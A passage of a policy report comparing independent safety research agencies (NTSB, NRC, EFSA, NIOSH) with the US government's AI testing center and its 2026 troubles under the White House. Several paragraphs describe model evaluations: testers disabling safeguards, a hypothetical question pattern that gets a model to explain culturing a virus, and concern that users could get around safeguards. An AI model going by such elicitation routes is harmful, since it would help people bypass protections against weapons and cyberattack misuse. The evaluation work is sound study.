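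Federal law also bars anyone from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Suppose a mechanic admits that her team skipped a step when it refitted a wheel. If the victims' lawyers could read the NTSB's conclusions to a jury, the airline would have a strong reason to dispute them, and perhaps to keep the mechanic away from the investigators. The protection is partial, because courts generally admit the investigators' factual reports, as distinct from the board's conclusions, and the bar does not stop the FAA from penalizing the airline over the same events.

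The 1970 Act gives NIOSH's reports no such protection. The mining companies that fought the diesel study told a court that publication would lead to lawsuits, so a similar bar might have weakened their motive to fight it. It would also have deprived sick miners of useful evidence. That loss is smaller in aviation, where crash victims already know what harmed them and can hire their own experts to examine the facts.

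Aviation also offers one of the few direct tests of whether people report more to someone who cannot punish them. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the program since 1976 and has received well over a million reports. It removes names before sharing anything, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The program's history supports the idea that fear of punishment suppresses information, but it does not show that moving the work to another agency is enough, because the anonymity and the waiver may have mattered more than NASA's separation from the FAA.

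### Ninety days to reply

The NTSB's clearest advantage over NIOSH is that its regulator has to reply to its recommendations. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the transportation secretary to answer each one in writing within 90 days. The secretary can accept or refuse all or part of it, but must give reasons for any refusal and a timetable for carrying out whatever the department accepts. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the answer.

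The duty falls on the secretary of transportation and not on the FAA by name, but the FAA is part of the department. The department's internal *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for recommendations that the NTSB considers urgent. It also requires the department's agencies to send the NTSB regular written updates on every open recommendation.

The Mine Act's duty to respond looks similar, but MSHA met it with a promise and then took 28 years to issue a silica rule. In transportation, the NTSB keeps tracking each recommendation after it gets a response, until the recommendation is closed. That usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The secretary of transportation must also report to Congress each year on the recommendations about airlines and explain any missed deadline.

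The NTSB has closed more than 13,000 recommendations, and the recipients carried out 82 percent of them. Another 1,143 were open on September 30, 2025, including 300 in aviation, according to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). OSHA has acted on a much smaller share of NIOSH's recommendations.

These figures make the NTSB look more influential than it is, at least over the FAA. The NTSB has sent recommendations to more than 2,470 recipients, including many companies and states, so the 82 percent rate is not the FAA's alone. A railroad can often comply by rewriting a manual or retraining its crews, while NIOSH usually asks for a national limit that thousands of employers would have to pay to meet. The NTSB also decides whether a response is acceptable, and it may accept an alternative to what it asked for. In 2025 it closed 17 aviation recommendations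 as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable, compared with 96 and 4 in all other kinds of transportation. One year's numbers are small, but they suggest aviation recommendations are harder to get adopted.

### What independence has bought the NTSB

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after takeoff, with 177 people on board. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The NTSB mainly blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory workers, but it also found that the FAA's inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing fix a repeated problem. An investigator employed by the FAA could have reported the agency's failure too, but would probably have found it harder to do so.

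The NTSB can also get quick results when the danger is obvious and the remedy is simple. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. On March 7 the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to keep helicopters and airliners apart near the airport, and the transportation secretary acted immediately.

The rest has gone more slowly. The January 2026 final report made 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and others. It traced the collision partly to the FAA's own safety oversight, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. In a July statement, the NTSB said the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" behind the crash.

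By then the NTSB was trying to get its recommendations into law. Most aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position, but they do not have to carry equipment that receives these broadcasts and shows the pilot where other aircraft are. The NTSB wants to require both. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one in April 2026 (Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*). The NTSB compared the bills and found that only the Senate bill would require the receiving equipment. Congress left for its August recess without agreeing on a final version.

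A duty to respond can therefore force a regulator to explain itself but not to act. When the FAA moves too slowly, the NTSB has to persuade Congress, just as NIOSH's supporters do when OSHA moves too slowly.

The NTSB has fared much better than NIOSH under the current administration. The White House exempted public safety jobs from its hiring freeze, and the NTSB finished fiscal 2025 with 416 employees, 29 fewer than Congress had directed. Separating a research body from the regulator evidently doesn't make cuts inevitable. It helps the NTSB that people see crashes on the news and expect someone to explain them.

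Members of the National Transportation Safety Board are less secure in their jobs than the law implies. The president appoints all five with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms, and the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. NIOSH's director lacks this protection, but a campaign by politicians helped him stay in office.

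The NTSB is also closer to enforcement than its reputation suggests, because it hears appeals from pilots and mariners whose licenses the government suspends. In 2025 it received 284 aviation cases. The 1970 Act gave appeals and research to separate agencies, the Review Commission and NIOSH. Investigators and judges can apparently share an agency without much harm, perhaps because neither wrote the rule or brought the case.

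### Why Congress gave the nuclear regulator its own researchers

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the same year that it made the NTSB independent. Since 1954 the commission had both promoted commercial nuclear power and licensed the plants. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the development of nuclear technology to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Energy Department. Licensing and safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

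Congress created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC, rather than keeping safety research outside the regulator as the 1970 Act had. It did so because of what had happened to safety research under the old commission.

A reactor's fuel stays dangerously hot after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pushed the emergency water out before it could flood the core. The Atomic Energy Commission issued interim rules and then held hearings that lasted more than a year. Some scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were adequate. The division that funded their work was also developing a new type of reactor, and critics accused it of underfunding safety research in favor of that project.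 In 1973 the commission's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from the division.

Congress concluded that a regulator had to be able to check a company's safety claims itself. Relying on the development agency for evidence would have made the NRC dependent on people whose job was to make nuclear power succeed. Congress also did not want the NRC designing reactors, so it expected the new office to focus on "confirmatory" research, which tests whether designs and safety systems work as their developers claim.

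The 1974 nuclear law and the 1970 Act rest on different ideas of what corrupts research. Supporters of NIOSH's independence worried about the power to punish, while Congress in 1974 worried about an interest in the technology's success. A regulator seemed a safe place for nuclear researchers because it had no such interest.

The cooling question gives some evidence that this could work. The NRC paid for tests at a larger experimental reactor in Idaho, which showed from late 1978 that the fuel stayed cooler than the usual cautious calculations predicted. This meant the NRC's rule was stricter than necessary, and in 1988 the agency amended it to let companies use more realistic calculations. But relaxing a rule pleases the industry, so this is a fairly easy test of candor. It would be harder for the NRC's researchers to report that the agency had licensed something unsafe, which is close to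 the situation that worries the Union of Concerned Scientists.

The Atomic Energy Commission had hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to estimate the chance of a serious reactor accident, and the NRC published the result in 1975. The summary made nuclear power look extremely safe compared with other hazards. A panel of outside scientists later found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The NRC had inherited the study from an agency that promoted nuclear power, so the case is weak evidence about research that a regulator designs itself. It does show how useful outside review can be when the agency publishing a study wants a reassuring answer.

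Even within the NRC, the research office is not fully independent of the promoters of nuclear power. The Energy Department's national laboratories do much of its work because few other places have the equipment. Since 1990, fees from the companies the NRC licenses have also covered most of the NRC's budget.

### Glyphosate and the European division

Europe's food law comes closest to the NIOSH model. During the mad cow crisis of the 1990s, a European Parliament inquiry accused the European Commission of playing down the danger to protect the beef market. The EU responded in 2002 by creating the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which only gives scientific opinions. The Commission and the member states decide what to allow, and national authorities carry out most inspections and impose the fines. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, both evaluates AI models and enforces rules on them.

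The Commission has to take EFSA's opinion into account, but it may also consider other factors, such as the economy, tradition and the need for precaution. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though a scientific committee had not supported it, but said that an institution that departs from such an opinion must explain why, with reasoning of a comparable scientific standard. EU judges created something like a duty to respond, which US law does not impose on OSHA when it disagrees with NIOSH.

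Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, has tested this arrangement more than any other substance. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November EFSA concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies had asked somewhat different questions. The cancer agency relied on public evidence, including studies of the products farmers spray, and asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer at all. EFSA concentrated on the pure chemical and also used unpublished studies manufacturers had submitted.

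Politicians then argued about it for two years. In November 2017, 18 of the 28 member states voted to renew the approval for five years, and nine voted against. EFSA reviewed it again and reported in July 2023 that it had found no "critical areas of concern," though some data were missing and more than half of the proposed uses posed a high long-term risk to wild mammals. The member states deadlocked, so the Commission, which had to decide before the approval ran out, renewed it until December 2033 with some new restrictions.

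Separating scientific assessment from the decision helped in the glyphosate dispute. EFSA did not change its conclusion on cancer to suit governments that wanted a ban, and those governments could vote against glyphosate without pretending that EFSA agreed. Anyone following the dispute could see what the EU's scientists had concluded and who had made the decision.

But the separation was incomplete in several places. A national authority writes the first draft of each pesticide assessment for EFSA. Germany did this for the 2015 opinion, and two years later the German agriculture minister's vote was decisive. In a 2019 analysis for members of the European Parliament, Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden found that the German institute had copied about half of its text on published health studies from the companies' application. The institute denied misleading anyone and said it was normal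 practice to adopt an applicant's text after checking it.

Some of EFSA's scientific terms also reflect policy choices. It calls a concern "critical" only if it affects every proposed use of a pesticide. A danger to mammals from 12 of 23 uses was therefore not critical, and the Commission could present the opinion as giving no grounds for refusal. A lower threshold might have led to a different main conclusion from the same data.

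Separation from the Commission did not by itself earn EFSA the public's trust, and EFSA's secrecy did further damage. It refused to release the manufacturers' unpublished cancer studies until an EU court overruled it in 2019. By then, more than a million people had signed a petition calling for a glyphosate ban and changes to how the EU approves pesticides. Since 2021 EFSA has had to publish the studies companies submit, except for confidential details.

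EFSA's findings are harder to set aside than NIOSH's because pesticide approvals expire, which has little to do with separating research from enforcement. The Commission must eventually renew an approval or let it lapse, and it needs an assessment to do so, though it has extended glyphosate's approval at least three times to give itself more time. When NIOSH recommends a lower limit, the old limit stays in force until OSHA acts. If the dust limits had expired every ten years, OSHA would probably have acted on NIOSH's 1974 silica recommendation before 2016.

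### Separating the two steps on paper

A government can also separate assessment from decisions without creating another agency. The best-known argument for this is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which examined NIOSH and OSHA among other agencies. Congress requested the report after bitter disputes over saccharin, nitrites, formaldehyde and asbestos. The 14-member committee included a scientist from the autoworkers' union and another from a chemical company, and it consulted officials from both NIOSH and OSHA.

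Congress wanted to know whether to separate risk assessment from regulation, and whether a single organization should assess risks for every agency. The committee compared agencies that did both jobs in one office, agencies with a separate assessment office, and regulators that got their assessments from outside. It also looked at panels of scientists who reviewed an agency's work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, is another body that does research, writes rules and enforces them.

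The committee feared that reorganization would cause delay and a loss of contact between scientists and regulators. It also thought reorganization would not address the main problem, which the National Academies summary describes as "the sparseness and uncertainty of the scientific knowledge." If nobody has studied a chemical at low doses, moving toxicologists to a separate organization will not produce the missing study. Finally, the committee worried that regulators who always got their assessments from elsewhere would gradually lose the ability to understand them, though it had not seen this happen.

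Instead it wanted each agency to keep two questions apart. Risk assessment asks how dangerous something is, and risk management asks what to do about it. The committee divided an assessment into four steps:

- whether the substance causes harm at all
- how the harm changes with the dose
- how much of it people are exposed to
- how great the resulting risk is, and how uncertain

Suppose an agency were considering a limit for dorvane, the invented solvent. Its scientists might write that exposure to 10 parts per million would damage the nerves of about 8 in 1,000 workers, that the true number could be from 1 to 30, and that they assumed harm rises in proportion to the dose. Outside scientists would review this document before the agency announced any decision. In a separate document, the agency's managers would explain that they chose 10 instead of 5 because small workshops could not afford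 the ventilation. An employer or a union could then tell whether it disagreed with the estimate or with the choice.

The committee wanted uniform guidelines under which every federal agency would make the same assumptions where data were lacking, such as proportional harm, with exceptions allowed. It also proposed a permanent expert board to draft and revise the guidelines.

The National Academies committee had some evidence that outside reviewers could help. By law, the EPA had to consult a scientific panel before it canceled a pesticide's registration. The panel usually agreed with the agency's assessments, and the committee thought this support made the EPA's decisions more credible and harder to challenge. The panel met in public, which may have made its criticism difficult to ignore.

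Outside bodies that did the assessments themselves had also succeeded at times. From 1972, the Food and Drug Administration asked 17 panels to judge the ingredients of nonprescription medicines. They met 522 times over nine years and reviewed 722 ingredients. Manufacturers accepted nearly all of their judgments on safety, often before the agency had issued a rule. The panels' task was easier than NIOSH's, because their judgments rarely threatened an important product. The agency had also chosen the questions and planned from the start to adopt most of the answers, whereas OSHA had little say in NIOSH's early agenda and made no such commitment. The panels' success suggests that outside research can shape rules when the regulator has asked for it.

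NIOSH defended its freedom to choose its own subjects. Lemen, who ran the division that wrote the criteria documents, told the committee in *Statement on Priority Setting and Quantitative Risk Assessment* that NIOSH should coordinate with the Labor Department but not be "solely guided by it." Lemen gave the example of plants that turn coal into liquid fuel. They employed few people, but NIOSH expected the industry to grow and had already published recommendations for it. The industry never grew much in the United States. NIOSH's work on popcorn flavorings is a better argument for the same freedom, since no regulator would have known to ask for it.

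Lemen's statement also shows that a regulator's legal troubles can change how a research agency works. After the 1980 benzene decision, NIOSH decided to estimate how many workers would fall ill at each level of exposure, as OSHA now had to. NIOSH had previously tended to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe, and it might have continued to do so if it had considered only its own mandate. In this case the pressure probably improved the research, because an estimate of how many people would be harmed helps anyone choosing a limit.

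NIOSH eventually adopted part of the committee's remedy by publishing a description of how it assesses chemical risks, according to AIHA's *NIOSH Incorporates Written Plans in Risk Assessment Process*. This description provided the written guidance that the committee had found missing. The EPA issued guidelines for assessing cancer risks in 1986.

The obvious weakness of separation on paper is that the same administrator still controls the people who write both documents. It also does not protect those people from cuts. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close the research office where many of its assessors worked. These researchers worked inside an agency with strong enforcement powers, yet they were no safer than NIOSH's. The layoffs at NIOSH are therefore weaker evidence against separation than they first appear.

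## The US government's AI testing center

Unlike NIOSH, the US government's AI testing center, a small unit of the Commerce Department, has no regulator to advise and no law that sets out its duties. Even with both, NIOSH came close to losing nearly all its staff. In 2026 the testing center lost two directors, apparently stopped publishing assessments of American models, and came increasingly under White House control.

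### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. It put the institute inside NIST, the measurement agency. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

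Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk quoted him as complaining that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations" for too long. He still wanted the center to check models. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he had told an awards ceremony a week earlier that companies needed somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it." The government therefore deliberately left the center without a matching regulator.

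In autumn 2026, the center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current duties. The center leads unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American and foreign models and looks for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it both examines the industry and defends it abroad.

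Congress has not written any of these duties into law, as Transformer pointed out in July, so a commerce secretary can change them as easily as the center's name.

### Testing by agreement

The center relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST could examine each company's major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department removed the details from its website the same month without explanation.

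Companies have their own reasons to volunteer for testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents rigorous testing as essential to public trust in AI, and a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals needs that trust. A company may also hope that cooperating will prevent mandatory rules.

The center and Britain's institute tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the results give an idea of how much a developer's consent matters. In one test, a model tries to break into a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the most capable American models completed 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

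The testers turned off some of the American models' safeguards to find out the most the models could do. Outsiders could hardly do this to a model on a company's own servers without the company's help. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the testers could run, so they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, which made the estimate less certain.

But a developer's consent to testing gives the center no influence over what happens after the test. Suppose a developer lends it a model two weeks before launch, and the testers find that a certain kind of question gets the model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. They tell the developer, which might fix the problem, dispute the test or launch on schedule. No law requires the developer to reply, and no agency is responsible for turning the finding into a rule.

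Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the center. Transformer reported that the center also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects. That gave it about $15 million in 2026. NIOSH's budget was about 24 times as large.

The size of the center's staff does not seem to be public, but Britain's institute has more than three times as many people. The center has a strong technical reputation. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend.

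### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, but he held the job for only four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

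The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. Both accounts could be true, since the department may have picked someone else on the White House's orders.

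Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him. There are good reasons to keep a company's recent employees away from tests of its models, but a rule excluding anyone who has worked at a leading AI company would also exclude many of the people best able to do the testing. The White House did not apply such a rule, since it left Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, in place.

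### The June order and the halt in publication

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on how the government should examine powerful models before their release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the center.

The order sets up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Defense Department, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

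Responsibility for all this went to the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but NIST is not among those the NSA must consult about which models to cover. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, the requirement to consult the Commerce Department appeared only in the signed version. A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

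A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its reviews of models while the administration carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The center could still test models internally and share results with other agencies. The pause came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause.

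Rivalry within the government may have contributed. Some officials told the Journal that, under the order, a new group would do work the center was already doing. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The security argument has some force, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks might give attackers ideas, while NIOSH can tell the public that diacetyl scars the lungs without helping anyone to hurt people. But the center's own publications that summer make the argument less convincing. On July 17 it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards allow it to help write software for cyberattacks, and that it blocks fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models do. The Kimi K3 results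 followed on July 23.

An attacker could use this information at least as easily as similar information about an American model that runs only on its developer's servers. The administration may have had other reasons to treat the two differently. A report on an American model could expose weaknesses in a product that millions of people use, or reveal what American intelligence agencies can do with it. It could also embarrass an American company, while a report that a Chinese model trails American ones fits the administration's message about American leadership.

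In late 2024 the center published the results of tests it ran with Britain on American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It does not appear to have published an assessment of a new American model since the June order.

### The ban on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organizations, to let them look for weaknesses in their software. In the week of June 9 it released Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models altogether, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

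This was the most forceful action the government had taken over the dangers of an AI model. The department used its powers over exports, which belong to its Bureau of Industry and Security. For once, AI testers and officials with binding powers worked in the same department, so the center's findings should have had their best chance of influencing a decision.

The government did not publish the order. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Reuters obtained Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Another reported concern was that users could get around the models' safeguards. The center's tests might have helped assess both concerns by showing how much better the models were at hacking than ones already available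 abroad, and how hard the safeguards were to defeat.

The center seems to have tested the model a few days before the ban, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributed to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gives Lutnick a larger role, but also describes Bessent as the person Amazon took its worries to about Anthropic's safety. Neither account includes the center among the decision-makers.

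Fall became involved afterward, when he held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls, ending what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) called an 18-day standoff. In his letter, he credited Anthropic with taking steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks, according to *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026). The center may well have helped work out those steps, but Transformer credits Bessent and Wiles with pressing the Commerce Department to reopen access.

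These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, who have reasons to exaggerate their own side's importance. Classified advice from the center could also have mattered without reporters hearing about it. But the center was apparently just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the Anthropic case was probably not an exception.

The ban could also make developers more reluctant to give the center their models, after seeing the Commerce Department test a rival's model and then force it off the market within days. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic would affect companies' compliance. None of the companies seems to have ended its testing agreement, though, and OpenAI asked for the center to have more money and support.

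Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release, but it wanted that power to be part of a "statutory process" based on technical facts, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). An employer whose production line was closed by OSHA would know which standard it had broken and could appeal to the Review Commission, whereas Anthropic had a private letter and whatever access it could get to senior officials.

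### A senator's letter and another resignation

On June 26, while the ban was still in force, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help researchers outside the government. He also pointed out that the center's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek, another Chinese model.

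Budd supported the NSA's role and wanted the two bodies to work together. His request allowed dangerous details to be kept secret, and the center's July reports on Chinese models would have satisfied part of it. Other members of Congress began asking in August why publication had stopped.

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for less than a month, became acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still open in November.

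By then other parts of the government were building programs similar to the center's work. The White House did not name the center among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. The June order made the Treasury responsible for creating such a clearinghouse.

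### The framework and the move toward the White House

The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August, roughly when the order required it. On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not released it. The order classified only the benchmarking process, not the framework for companies. National security might explain keeping some of the framework secret, since publishing the exact threshold for a dangerous model could help a developer stay just below it. Without the text, however, outsiders could not tell what developers had agreed to or what part the center would play.

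The center's publications were reportedly halted because the order was unfinished. If the pause was only meant to last until the new system was ready, the administration could have lifted it in the autumn, but it apparently did not. In September Trump also asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration did not explain how it would check their compliance.

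In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information first reported the plan, and Reuters relayed it in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and argued that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI.

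According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross already shared control of the center when he helped stop its reports in June. The White House may then have been running the center for most of the year, and the October plan would have made this arrangement more visible.

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. According to the story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics fear that the administration will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding.

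The second argument has some merit. The center's distance from the White House had not protected it in April or June, and had kept it out of the most important decisions. A director who sees the president's advisers every day might at least get them to read a test result. But this influence depends on the director staying on good terms with those advisers, and there is no sign yet of the extra money. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for Congress to find out who told the center to do what.

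The center has continued to publish guidance on methods. By early December, NIST was asking for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift," or how much an AI model improves someone's ability to do a task, such as making a weapon. It had also listed new advice on preparing for incidents during model training and testing. This work is useful and carries little political risk because it does not judge any company's product. The Commerce Department does not appear to have named a permanent director for the center by then.

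### How the center compares with NIOSH

| | NIOSH | The Commerce center |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Duties in the 1970 Act and in mine safety law | No statute of its own |
| Access | Legal right to enter workplaces and seek records | Company's consent |
| Publication | Regulations require a report after each hazard evaluation | At the administration's discretion |
| Department's main interest | Public health | Economic growth |
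| Director | Six-year term, but removable by the secretary | No term set by law |
| Matching regulators | OSHA and MSHA | None |

The difference in legal basis has only a limited effect in practice. The 1970 Act did not stop the health department from sending layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff. But a coal miner had grounds to sue, because a separate mine safety law required NIOSH to screen miners for black lung. Nobody could bring a similar case if the Commerce Department stopped testing AI models, because no law requires it to.

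NIOSH clearly has stronger powers of access than the center. Westinghouse and General Motors withheld medical records until courts ruled against them, but the center could not take an AI developer to court for refusing it access. The leading American companies have mostly agreed to testing so far, so a legal right of access might usually add little. It would matter most when a company had something to hide or wanted to launch a model before the tests were finished.

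NIOSH and the center may differ most in their freedom to publish. In August 2026, NIOSH reported a steep rise in black lung while the administration was trying to expand coal mining. During the same months, under the same president, the center apparently published nothing about new American models. However, the court order from the miner's case protected the NIOSH staff who do the black lung work.

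The two departments also have different interests. The health department has no particular stake in the profits of foundries or popcorn plants. The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, and it has given the center part of that job. Congress addressed the same conflict in 1974, when it took nuclear safety away from an agency that was also promoting nuclear power. The ban on Mythos and Fable shows that the department can be harsh to an American company, but the administration was already feuding with that company. A better test would be whether the department is willing to publish bad news about a company the administration favors.

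### What a statute or a regulator would change

A statute modeled on the 1970 Act would fix only some of these problems. It would not have saved Burns's job, because the health secretary can remove NIOSH's director without giving a reason. Stronger protection against removal, like that given to members of the National Transportation Safety Board, might have made the White House hesitate, though it did not stop Trump from dismissing the board's vice chairman.

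A statute could help most with the publication halt. If a law required the center to publish a summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days, officials could not stop the reports with a private instruction. They would have to claim a national security exception each time, and Congress could ask to see the evidence. A law could also give the center the right to examine models. Some bills in Congress would at least write its existing role into law.

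But a statute alone would not have given the center a say over Mythos and Fable. The center lacked that say mainly because there was no regulator. Nobody in the government had the job of receiving the center's results, comparing them with a known standard and publishing a decision. The decision went instead to whoever had the president's attention, and a test result was one consideration among many. Even a regulator might have ignored the center, as OSHA has ignored much of what NIOSH sent it, but this would have been easier to see.

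The lack of a regulator probably also helps explain why the center has lost its independence. When the White House makes decisions about individual models itself, it needs technical advice, and the center has some of the few people in government who can give it. In the 1980s, critics of separation told the National Academies committee that people who decide about risks need to work with people who understand them. The official who wanted the center's leaders closer to the decisions was making much the same argument. With a separate AI regulator, the White House would have less reason to take over the center, although it could still pressure both the center and the regulator.

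## Bills in Congress that would combine or separate AI testing and regulation

The Commerce center has no statute of its own and no regulator to receive its findings. Three texts written in the House in 2026 would provide one or both, and each divides testing from regulation differently. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led all three, so the differences do not come from a partisan dispute. Some may follow committee boundaries, since the House Science Committee oversees NIST but shares jurisdiction over AI regulation with the Energy and Commerce Committee.

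### Who would do what

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June. It would move the center out of NIST and place it directly under the commerce secretary. The center would continue to evaluate American and foreign models, and would also license independent verification organizations, private auditors that check a developer's safety practices. A developer that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year would have to hire one. The auditors would report to the center, which could order extra audits, revoke an auditor's license or refer a case to the attorney general.

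The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would keep the center in NIST as a research body and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center could test models under voluntary agreements with developers, but its director would be denied "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority." The bill would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study whether to move the center elsewhere in the department. The Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

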